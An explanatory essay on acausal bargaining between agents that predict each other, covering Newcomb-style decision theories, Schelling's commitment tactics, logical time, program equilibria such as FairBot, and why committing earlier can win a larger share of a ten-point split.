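# Logical time and commitment races in acausal bargaining

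## Bargaining with agents one can never contact

Acausal bargaining is bargaining between agents that can predict each other but can never exchange a message. Each works out what the other would do and acts on that, and they either reach a division of the gains or fail to. The standard examples put the agents in regions of the universe so far apart that light will never pass between them. Most writing on the subject is informal and appears in posts and comment threads from 2009 onwards, many of them on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Economists have worked for longer on the underlying problem of how two parties split something when each has only its expectations about the other to go on.

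### A trade without contact

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend units on Alice's aims or on Bob's. Each unit spent on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's aims has diminishing returns. When either agent spends x units on them, Bob gains √(2x), so 2 units bring him 2 but 8 units bring him only 4.

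If each pursues only its own aims, Alice ends with 10 and Bob with √10, about 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 8 from her own units and 3 from Bob's, 11 in all. Bob gets 2 from each side, 4 in all. Both do better because the last 3 units Bob was spending on himself help Alice much more than they helped him.

Alice and Bob live in places that cannot affect each other, though each cares about what happens in both. They cannot meet to sign a contract, so any cooperation between them has to rest on prediction. The simplest case is two computer programs with identical source code, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Neither can influence the other, but each can be sure that the other will make the same choice, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects.

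Alice and Bob aren't copies, so each must be able to work out what the other would do, for instance by simulating the other. Suppose Bob's rule is to spend 3 units on Alice's aims if Alice would spend 2 on his, and otherwise to keep all 5. Alice works this out, and has a matching rule of her own. She can't let Bob do his part and then keep her 10 units, because Bob predicts what she will actually do, including any last-minute change of heart, and doesn't help her if she would cheat. Acausal trade is this kind of exchange, in which each agent serves the other's aims because it predicts that the other will do the same if and only if it does.

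Treutlein thinks that trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems, and that humans could at most manage a version that relies on similarity, as the identical programs do. The agents may also be unsure that there is anyone to trade with. *Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017) models agents who sit in separate rooms, never meet, and may not know whether the other rooms are occupied. Such doubt reduces the gains from trade. When returns follow a square root, Treutlein finds that the gains fall roughly with the square of each side's belief in the other.

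### Acting on a prediction already made

Even if Bob can predict Alice perfectly, she might wonder why she should pay, since by the time she acts she can't change his prediction. Decision theorists disagree about whether the prediction should still affect her choice, and they usually argue the point through Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both.

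Under causal decision theory, an agent should do whatever brings about good outcomes, even when the act is a sign of bad outcomes that it doesn't cause. Joyce (2009) stresses this point in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. In Newcomb's problem, the million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. If Alice follows causal decision theory, she keeps her 10 units, because spending them won't change what Bob does.

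Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs them. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so an evidential player takes only that box. An evidential Alice gives up her 2 units if doing so is strong enough evidence that Bob does his part. But her act gives her no new evidence about what she has already seen, so if the closed box were made of glass and she could see the million, she would take both.

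The cryptography engineer Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief, even after it has learned more. In the usual illustration, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, values the rescue at 10, the payment at 1 and being left behind at 0. A traveller who follows causal or evidential decision theory would keep the money once in town, so the driver leaves them behind and they get 0. An updateless traveller would pay, so the driver rescues them and they get 9.

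Updateless agents will pay even when they know they have lost a bet. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, an agent holds $100 and a fair coin lands heads. A predictor asks for the $100 and explains that on tails it would have given the agent $10,000 if it had predicted that the agent would pay on heads. The policy of paying is worth $5,050 on average and the policy of refusing is worth $100, so the updateless agent pays. Causal and evidential agents refuse at that point, although the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

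Not everyone accepts that paying is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a close relative of Dai's theory partly by arguing that its followers end up with more. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that people who take one transparent box mostly leave richer, but holds that the rational choice is to take both, which guarantees an extra $1,000. This dispute matters less for bargaining than it might seem, because Bob needs to know which kind of agent Alice is, and he can know that without settling whether she ought to be that kind.

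### Ten points to divide

So far each agent has spent 2 units on Bob's aims, but that amount was arbitrary. If each spends x units, Alice ends with 15 − 2x and Bob with 2√(2x). Alice does better than her original 10 if x is below 2.5, and Bob does better than his 3.16 if x is above 1.25. At x = 1.5, Alice gets 12 and Bob about 3.5, while at x = 2.25 they get 10.5 and about 4.2. Any x between 1.25 and 2.5 leaves both better off than no trade, but changing x within that range helps one agent at the other's expense. Their willingness to trade therefore doesn't determine which x they will end up with.

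Armstrong sets the difficulty aside by stipulating that a fair deal gives both sides the same benefit. Treutlein suggests that agents might instead converge on the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from bargaining theory that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Here, that deal has an x of about 1.85, with 11.3 for Alice and 3.8 for Bob. The formula might work as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without talking because it stands out. But it stands out only to agents who expect each other to use it, and nothing in it would stop an Alice who thinks she can get x down to 1.3. The formula also depends on what happens if there is no deal, which Treutlein treats as an open question for agents who never actually negotiate.

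A simpler game isolates the problem. Two agents each name a demand on 10 points. If the demands sum to at most 10, each gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get 0. With only three of the possible demands, the payoffs (Alice's first) look like this:

| | Bob demands 3 | Bob demands 5 | Bob demands 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice demands 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Alice demands 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
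| **Alice demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the most, taking the other side's behaviour as fixed. If Alice demands 7 and Bob demands 3, each demand is the best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing alone. The same is true of 5 and 5, 3 and 7, and 9 and 1. Best responses alone don't favour the even split over the others, though it looks natural because the two positions are identical.

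The economist Thomas Schelling described this predicament in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Both sides prefer any outcome within some range to no agreement, but at every point in that range at least one side would have been willing to concede more, and the other side knows it. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. Since the logic of the situation doesn't determine an outcome, he looked for one in the bargainers' tactics.

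### Winning by giving up options

The best-known of these tactics comes from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses face, and if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst result for both. (Without the 5s, the table above is very nearly this game, with 3 for swerving and 7 for driving on.) Suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. That car can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best response is to swerve. As Kokotajlo (2019) puts it in *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post that much of the later debate refers to, the first driver to throw out the wheel wins.

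Throwing out the wheel is a commitment, which is a fixed rule for one's own future behaviour that later information will not change, except in ways the rule itself allows. The rule can include conditions, so Bob's rule of giving 3 units if Alice would give 2 is also a commitment if he can't depart from it. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to believe that the agent will stick to it even when breaking it would benefit the agent. Merely announcing "I won't swerve" has little credibility, because the driver still has good reason to swerve at the last second.

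Schelling's essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits with a fundamental influence on game theory. The essay's central claim about bargaining is that the power to constrain an opponent can come from "the power to bind oneself". In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so bluffing is useless. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $16,500 would then cost the buyer $21,500, more than the house is worth to them. Because the buyer would now lose by paying any price above $16,000, they will refuse to, and the seller, who can see the bet, can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

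The buyer gained by making their own position worse. Schelling explains this with a phrase from accident law, saying that the commitment leaves the other party with the "last clear chance" to avoid the bad outcome. Only the seller can now save the deal by giving way. Weakness is useful in general for the same reason. A negotiator whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months is in a better position than one who is free to use their own judgement.

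Such devices can fail. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. If that works, the buyer is no longer committed. Schelling thought the interesting questions in most real bargaining were empirical ones about who can commit, by what means, and how sure the other side can be of it.

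The buyer must also make the commitment visible to the seller, and make it before the seller commits. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. And if the seller has already sworn to take no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet only prevents the sale. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins. If the same people bargain by letter, and the oath takes effect on signature, two letters can cross in the post and bind the two sides to incompatible prices.

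Alice and Bob can't even write to each other, but prediction can do some of what seeing a commitment does in the house sale. If Bob can work out that Alice is fixed on demanding 7 of the 10 points, he is in the seller's position, and his best response is to demand 3. Alice doesn't necessarily need a bet or a board of directors to bind herself, either. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes an updateless agent as one that acts as it would have committed itself to act, so anyone who can predict it can treat its policy as binding. This also gives such agents a particular incentive to settle their policies early.

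Being quick is harder to replace. Schelling calls the first commitment "a kind of 'first move'", and in a house sale everyone can tell who made it. Alice and Bob have no common sequence of offers, and they are trying to predict each other. Treutlein observes that an agent in this position can't forecast the other side and then choose, because what the other side would do may depend on how the agent is committed to respond. Kokotajlo still speaks of agents committing "first" and "later" in such cases, but adds that the words don't refer to clock time. They therefore need some other meaning, and the leverage that Schelling found in commitment depends on there being one.

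## Logical time: the order of decisions without a clock

In August 2009, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed in a comment thread how agents that predict each other would negotiate, and Yudkowsky listed "who acts first" among the open problems. Game theorists usually solve a game with several moves by backward induction. They work out what the last player would do in each situation, then what the previous player would do knowing that, and so on back to the first move. Dai realised that this method needs an order of moves, and that the dates on which such agents decide can't provide one. He proposed taking the order from the agents' ability to simulate each other.

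Suppose Alice can simulate Bob. Dai meant by this that she has trustworthy information about his source code, and either enough computing power to run it or enough intelligence to analyse it by reliable shortcuts. Suppose also that Bob can't simulate Alice. Then Bob decides first and Alice second, even if Alice acts a thousand years before he does. She has to take his decision as given, while he can treat hers as depending on his. In the ten-point game, Bob can reason that if he demands 6, Alice will foresee it and demand 4. (Going first suits him here, though in other games it is better to be the one who knows.)

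In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can simulate the other can always pick the winning move. But Dai imagined an opponent who picks a move by calculating so many digits of pi that the first player lacks the computing power to repeat the calculation and predict the move. If both players have the same computing power, each can use almost all of it on a calculation with no known shortcut and play the result, so neither can work out the other's move. Dai's criterion then puts neither player first. It also gives no single order when each agent can predict the other, as Alice and Bob can.

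Later writers generalized the idea. They call one decision logically later than another if the agent making it takes the other decision into account, for example by simulating it. Logical time is the resulting informal ordering.

### Imagined games and read faces

The term "logical time" came out of a conference call. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Abram Demski, 2018) explains it with a game of chess. A player considers moving a bishop, plays the game out in their head, sees that they would lose a few moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. The losing game never takes place on the board, but how it would go is a fact of logic, and the player's real move depends on that fact. The real game is therefore logically later than the imagined one.

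In Demski's other example, the driver who finds the traveller in the desert is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his research on facial expressions. He predicts whether the traveller will pay by reading their face, not by simulating them. He has seen many faces and learned what those people went on to do, and this traveller is similar enough to them for that experience to apply. In Demski's picture, a fact about how expressions correlate with behaviour comes much earlier in logical time, and it connects Ekman's guess to what the traveller will do in town. An agent can thus predict a decision quite well without being able to run the computation behind it.

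On this view, predicting something means trying to get later than it in logical time. Two agents trying to predict each other are competing to be later, although Demski adds that in Chicken an agent wants, in a sense, to be earlier.

Logical truth is timeless, but any system of logic has to prove its truths in some order. One commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, thought "logical" was a strange word for the idea and preferred "functional", but Demski kept the name because of this paradox.

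### Dating a decision by its proof

Demski's simplest model takes that order literally. In it, a machine proves every theorem of some set of axioms, starting with the shortest proofs, and the logical date of a fact is when the machine proves it. If Alice and Bob are computer programs, then "Bob demands 6" is a mathematical fact about Bob's code, so it has a date too. If Alice chooses by simulating Bob, a proof of what she does will normally have to include a proof of what he does, which makes it longer. Bob then comes first, as Dai says. The model also suggests that an agent considering its options should hold fixed whatever has an earlier date than its own decision and let everything later vary.

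But the length of a proof depends on the axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so adding that as an axiom gives a stronger system, PA+1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program for which the choice of axioms matters. FairBot cooperates with another program if PA proves that the other program will cooperate with FairBot, and defects otherwise.

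Suppose FairBot meets a program that always defects. The idealised FairBot can consult proofs of any length, finds none that its opponent cooperates, and so defects. A predictor reasoning in PA can't predict this, because it would need to know that PA never proves a certain falsehood, and hence that PA is consistent. A predictor using PA+1 can predict it easily. FairBot is later than this predictor in having access to longer proofs, but earlier in using weaker axioms. Demski describes this as logical time with two dimensions.

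Agents who see only one of logical time's two dimensions can get the order of decisions wrong. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor uses stronger axioms than the player. The player sees that the predictor's calculation is short, places it before their own choice, and concludes that the choice can't affect it. So the player takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. An observer with the stronger axioms can tell that the prediction comes after the choice, and that a player who acted as if they controlled the prediction would do better. The player's own axioms are too weak to show this.

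### Merging the two dimensions

Demski returns to a single dimension with logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents this method, which assigns probabilities to facts that thinking alone could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such facts. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

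Garrabrant and colleagues model the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price each day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A slow process produces proofs. If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day and, once the sentence was proved, make 50 cents a day without end. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit like this. More exactly, no trader whose strategy a computer can work out in a reasonable time (polynomial in the number of days) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

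Prices therefore come to predict theorems before the proofs arrive. Take a series of theorems that are easy to write down but take 1 day to prove, then 10 days, then 100, and so on. A trader could wait until the price of the latest theorem was clearly below $1, buy a share, collect when the proof arrived, and start again. Since no trader can keep profiting this way, the price of the nth theorem on the nth day has to approach $1, however long the proof takes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor also learns to predict the results of computations far too long for it to run. If it starts from PA, it also learns not to expect contradictions in stronger systems' proofs up to any length that a program can specify.

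An inductor that has run long enough can therefore predict what stronger axioms would predict. Demski concludes that strength and computing time are more or less the same thing, so logical time roughly measures how long an agent has been thinking.

An agent that thinks for less time can sometimes still predict one that thinks for longer. If the longer-thinking agent settles into a reliable pattern, an inductor that has run for a fairly short time can learn the pattern and forecast the agent's decisions. Dai's "reliable shortcuts" allowed for this too. But a forecast made without running the other agent can be wrong, and Demski takes this to mean that the late agent always adds a little information that the early predictor lacked.

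It is hard to say how often a logical inductor will be wrong. All of the guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". If all of an inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day were replaced with nonsense, it would still count as a logical inductor. So if Alice and Bob bargain once, on a particular day, the theorems don't establish that either will predict the other correctly.

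### When each agent is later than the other

In a Nash equilibrium, such as Alice's 7 and Bob's 3, each player's action is a best response to what the others do. Alice's 7 is best if she takes Bob's 3 as given, which would put her later than Bob in logical time, but the same reasoning would put Bob later than Alice. Demski infers that Nash equilibria rely on a loop in logical time, and leaves open whether such loops make sense or are a flaw in traditional game theory.

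*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (2024), by the pseudonymous StrivingForLegibility, defines "strategic time" by the flow of information between decisions. Two decisions can be related in four ways: no information flows between them, Bob can respond to Alice's decision, Alice can respond to Bob's, or each tries to respond to the other's. Only the last is a loop. In an ordinary simultaneous game, no information flows, so a Nash equilibrium means only that Alice wouldn't want to change her demand if she learned Bob's. In a loop, she knows Bob's demand and has chosen hers in response.

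These two views can be reconciled. Anyone can check that 7 and 3 are best responses to each other without reasoning in a loop. But if Alice and Bob are to arrive at 7 and 3 by each working out what the other will demand, there is a loop, because each has to reason from the other's decision.

Two programs can't form a loop by each simulating the other and then responding, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither would ever produce an answer. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way round this problem in 2004. Fortnow (2008) explains it in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* using the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium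 is for both to defect.

Now suppose that each player submits a program to play for them, and that each program can read the other's code. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The two programs cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1. This pair of programs is a program equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing only their own program. The equilibrium is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect against it.

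FairBot is more robust because it looks at what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so the outcome isn't obvious. Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that they cooperate. By this theorem, if PA can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", then PA can prove S itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

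1. By the way the programs work, if PA proves A then B is true, and if PA proves B then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if PA proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true. PA itself can carry out this reasoning.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot finds its proof and both cooperate, without either having to follow an endless chain of simulations. The argument also works for FairBots that search only for proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this length-limited theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models can also write programs that read their opponents' code and adapt to it, as those tested in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*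 (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) did.

Some loops have no consistent solution. StrivingForLegibility's example is ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. When it plays against itself, a proof of cooperation would make it defect, so no such proof can exist. Both copies therefore cooperate, though neither can prove that the other will.

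Other loops have more than one solution. Suppose each of two programs cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Both defect, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of defection.

This is a problem for bargaining, where the programs' ability to respond to each other doesn't determine how they divide the points. Suppose Alice's program demands 7 if it can prove that Bob's demands 3, and otherwise demands 10. Bob's demands 3 if it can prove that Alice's demands 7, and otherwise demands 10. By the same four steps, Alice gets 7 and Bob gets 3, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But swapping the 7 and the 3 in both programs gives Bob the 7, and replacing both numbers with 5 gives an even split.

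### Playing the same game many times without playing it twice

Another way to end the regress is to give it a small chance of stopping at every step. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program of Oesterheld's that usually simulates the other program and copies what it does, but occasionally cooperates without simulating anything. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it copies the cooperation. In repeated games, game theorists call this behaviour tit-for-tat: a player cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move.

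According to Demski, agents who are aware of logical time can play tit-for-tat in any single game. An agent forecasts a decision problem by looking at similar problems small enough for it to work through, including the same game between the same players when both have had less time to think. If Alice has an hour to think, she can look at how she and Bob would play after one minute or after ten. These smaller games are logically earlier than hers, so she can treat them as previous rounds, cooperating if Bob cooperated in them and defecting if he defected. *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) develops a similar idea, in which agents base what they do in one situation on how they behave in others.

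It is less clear why Alice should cooperate in the game that counts. In a repeated game she cooperates because Bob will respond in the next round, but here she won't meet him again. Kovarik and colleagues describe a precise version of this problem, in which two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing a Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. Watching the simulation doesn't help if the simulated agents have nothing to watch. An agent that has just watched a simulation then knows it is real and that nobody will respond to its choice, so it defects.

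Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before acting, the agents in that simulation watch another, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device does not start another simulation. The innermost pair of agents acts first, the next pair sees what they did, and the real pair acts last. Only the real pair's actions affect the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with slightly less weight on each successive round.

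With the payoffs above, suppose both agents defect if they have seen a defection and cooperate otherwise. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. If it defects and is real, it gets 4. In the other 99% of cases, the agents further out see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff is 1. Defecting is therefore worth 1.03 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

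Tit-for-tat between Alice and Bob seems to need a similar condition. Alice has a reason to cooperate if, as far as she can tell, some logically later version of Bob may look at what she does. If she is certain that her decision is the last in the order, she no longer has that reason. Similarly, in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, they defect in every round in every Nash equilibrium.

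### Almost any outcome

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also allows many other outcomes. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about future rounds, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. In the ten-point game, Bob can hold Alice down to 0 by demanding 10, and she can do the same to him. So any division that leaves both with something can be an equilibrium, even if it wastes most of the points.

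For instance, suppose Alice and Bob are in the nested simulations and both follow the rule of demanding 2 unless anyone has ever demanded something else, in which case they demand 10. In a single ordinary game, each would do better to demand 8. In the nested simulations, an agent that demands 8 gets it only if it is real, which has a 1% chance. Otherwise, the real agents both demand 10 and get nothing. Demanding 8 therefore yields an expected 0.08 points, while sticking to 2 yields 2. So both stick to 2 and leave 6 of the 10 points unclaimed.

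Kovarik and colleagues note that agents can use the same kind of threat for extortion, such as forcing the other side to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. They still expect joint simulation to help in practice, because both sides would have to agree to it and would do so only if they expected to gain. Alice and Bob don't have this protection if each is already reasoning about smaller versions of their game, because neither can stop the other from doing so.

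Programs that read each other's code have the same problem. Fortnow reports that Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Fortnow proves a more general folk theorem for a model in which payoffs shrink slightly with every step of computation and a program that never halts gets nothing. A wide range of outcomes can still be equilibria in that model.

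Demski sees a problem with repeated games besides the number of equilibria. A player's moves affect their own score and also teach the other player what to expect, and it is hard to say how to pursue both aims at once. A commenter, migueltorrescosta, suggested letting players learn from repeated play but not react to particular past rounds. Demski replied that learning couldn't be separated from reacting in this way. In Chicken, a "learning method" could test whether driving straight teaches the other player to swerve, and then always drive straight. Repeating the repeated game to learn how to play it doesn't help either, because that just makes a longer repeated game.

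According to a partial result in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, logical inductors of similar strength that play each other repeatedly converge to a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which everyone follows signals, as drivers follow traffic lights, and nobody gains by ignoring theirs. In an example involving Chicken, one inductor starts out biased towards driving straight on even-numbered days and the other on odd-numbered days. Each learns to swerve on the other's days, and the habit plausibly lasts after the original bias has gone, though the post doesn't prove this.

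The result doesn't hold if one inductor is strong enough to simulate the other's best move. It also covers only agents that consider the payoff from one decision at a time, and Demski complains that ignoring that the game is repeated leaves them worse off even on that one decision.

### How far the ordering can be trusted

Demski calls logical time "an informal concept", tells readers not to take it too seriously, and isn't interested in defining it formally. Demski thinks the formal work belongs to a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would explain what else would be true if a given program produced a different output. Logical time is a picture of such a theory and adds nothing to it. Without the theory, there is no general way to settle whether Alice's decision depends on Bob's. The proof-length model assigns every decision a logical time, but that time can change with the choice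 of axioms.

Agents may also disagree about the order. In a reply to Demski, the commenter dranorter recalled the example that first made the term appealing. Ekman has already caught the traveller lying about paying. The traveller wants a second chance, but repeating the promise won't help, because they are still the person who lied a moment ago. They need to show that logical time has passed, meaning that they have taken in how earlier versions of themselves cheated earlier Ekmans, how Ekman learned from this, and how later versions of themselves therefore died in the desert. They also have to show that they won't reason their way to a different conclusion during the drive.

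This would be fairly easy if the traveller and Ekman had the same imaginary history in mind. But as dranorter points out, they may be unable to agree on one, or have no incentive to. Alice and Bob could have the same difficulty. Suppose Alice treats shorter versions of their own game as the earlier rounds, while Bob uses games between other agents who resemble them. If the players cooperate in her rounds and defect in his, Alice will cooperate and Bob will defect, even though both are playing tit-for-tat.

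## Why deciding earlier can win a larger share

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that her decision comes before his. In the ten-point game, Alice decides to demand 9 without working out what Bob will demand. Bob works out her demand, and his best response is to demand 1. Alice gets 9 of the 10 points, even though the rules treat both players the same.

Her demand for 9 works because Bob would lose the remaining 1 point if he asked for more. If she demanded all 10, Bob would get nothing whatever he did, so he might as well ask for 5 and leave her with nothing too.

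### What Alice relies on

Alice's demand succeeds only if Bob predicts it, she won't change it, and he gives his best response to it.

If Bob can't predict that Alice will commit to demanding 9, her commitment can't influence him, and he has no reason to ask for as little as 1. He will probably ask for 5, so the demands will sum to 14 and both will get nothing.

Suppose instead that Bob can predict Alice, but she hasn't finished thinking. She plans to demand 9, but she also plans to work out what Bob will do, and she would drop to 5 if she found him committed to demanding 5. Bob can then commit to 5 and let her find out. He predicts the demand she will make after all her thinking, so a plan to demand 9 that she would abandon gives her no leverage. Because she left herself room to respond to him, his decision comes before hers in logical time.

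Finally, Bob might predict the 9, know that Alice will never change it, and still ask for 5. He gives up only the 1 point he could have had, while Alice loses the 5 she would have got from a fair demand. So if she can foresee his policy of refusing unfair demands, she has no reason to make one.

Kokotajlo's argument about commitment concerns agents that don't have such policies. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" in a narrow sense, for an agent that looks only at expected consequences from now on and ignores how its options came about. This agent gives Alice her 9 because it would otherwise get nothing instead of 1 point, even though Alice engineered that choice. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards for this reason. They are also bullies, because they will make the same kind of demand on anyone they expect to give way.

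Alice can exploit Bob without simulating him. She only needs to know that he can predict her and that he best-responds. From this she can work out how he would respond to any demand, so she picks the demand whose response suits her best. Bob has the harder job, because he has to work out which demand she has chosen.

### How reliable the prediction has to be

Predictions can be wrong. Suppose Bob detects a demand for 9 with probability q, and asks for 5 if he doesn't detect it. Demanding 9 then brings Alice an average of 9q points, while demanding 5 brings her 5 for certain. Demanding 9 is therefore better on average only if q is greater than 5/9, or about 56%.

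If Bob detects the demand 70% of the time, Alice averages 6.3 points by demanding 9, and Bob averages 0.7. The pair lose an average of 3 of the 10 points to failed deals. Alice still prefers this to an even split, which would give her 5.

By the same calculation, smaller demands need a higher chance of detection to be worth making. A demand for d points is worth making if q is greater than 5/d, so Bob must detect a demand for 7 more than about 71% of the time, and a demand for 6 more than about 83%. A failed demand loses Alice the same 5 points whatever its size, while a smaller one gains her less when it works. An agent that is going to overreach therefore seems to do best by demanding as much as it can.

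But Bob may be unsure how much Alice is demanding. Suppose he thinks she is demanding 9 with probability p and 5 otherwise. He gets 1 either way if he asks for 1, and 5(1 − p) on average if he asks for 5, so asking for 1 is better only if p is above 80%. If Alice's larger demand is 7 instead of 9, he can ask for 3, which is better than asking for 5 if p is above 40%.

| Alice demands | How often Bob must give way for this to pay | How sure Bob must be before he gives way |
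| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 83% | 20% |
| 7 | 71% | 40% |
| 8 | 63% | 60% |
| 9 | 56% | 80% |

So a larger demand can fail more often and still be worth making, but Bob must be surer of it before he gives in. If he can run Alice's code and be certain, she can try for 9. If he has only an impression of her, as Ekman has of the traveller in the desert, a demand for 7 may succeed where 9 would fail.

Alice's demand works only if Bob detects it, believes that she won't change it, and is the sort of agent that gives way. If these conditions are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of about 82% for the chance of all three to reach 5/9.

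### A weak player against a strong predictor

Alice needs only general facts about Bob, so she can be a much weaker reasoner than he is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a game they credit to a 2011 description by Slepnev. A human and an updateless agent play essentially the ten-point game, for whole-dollar amounts. The agent can fully simulate the human. The human doesn't really know how the agent works, but remembers hearing that it is a very powerful predictor. The human concludes that the agent will foresee whatever they write and adjust to it, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

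Soares and Fallenstein call the result uncomfortable because the agent with more predictive power loses to the "dumber" one. It is almost as if the human gains an "epistemic high ground" by being unable to predict the agent.

The agent in this example follows a version of Dai's theory that works by searching for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, checks each of its options for a proof in Peano arithmetic that taking the option would lead to that outcome. It takes the first option that has such a proof. (Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires determining whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice.) When the human writes 9, no number the agent could write would bring it more than $1. Writing 1 would provably bring it $1, so it writes 1.

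In a later forum discussion, a commenter told Soares that a really powerful agent wouldn't write 1. It would reason that if it always picked 5 in this game, people would know that nobody could bully it, and the human would be less likely to write 9. Soares agreed that a good decision theory should reason this way. But the proof-based agent's definition directly implies that it writes 1. Soares thought the difficulty was turning the commenter's reasoning into an algorithm.

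The definition leads to 1 because the human's number doesn't depend on the agent's. The human relies on a general belief about powerful predictors rather than working out what this particular agent will write, and would write 9 even if the belief were false in this case. The agent can therefore prove that the human writes 9 without assuming anything about its own choice. A policy of always picking 5 would help the agent against people who had learned of the policy, but against this human it would leave both players with nothing.

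### "Stupid winners"

Dai and Yudkowsky had already run into this problem in their 2009 comment thread. To Yudkowsky, deciding logically second always seemed to be a disadvantage, since in Chicken it lets the other driver win by throwing out the steering wheel. But he also thought that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power or knowledge, since it can always leave computing power unused or follow the strategy it would have followed if it had known less. If it still regrets having them, something is wrong with how it makes decisions.

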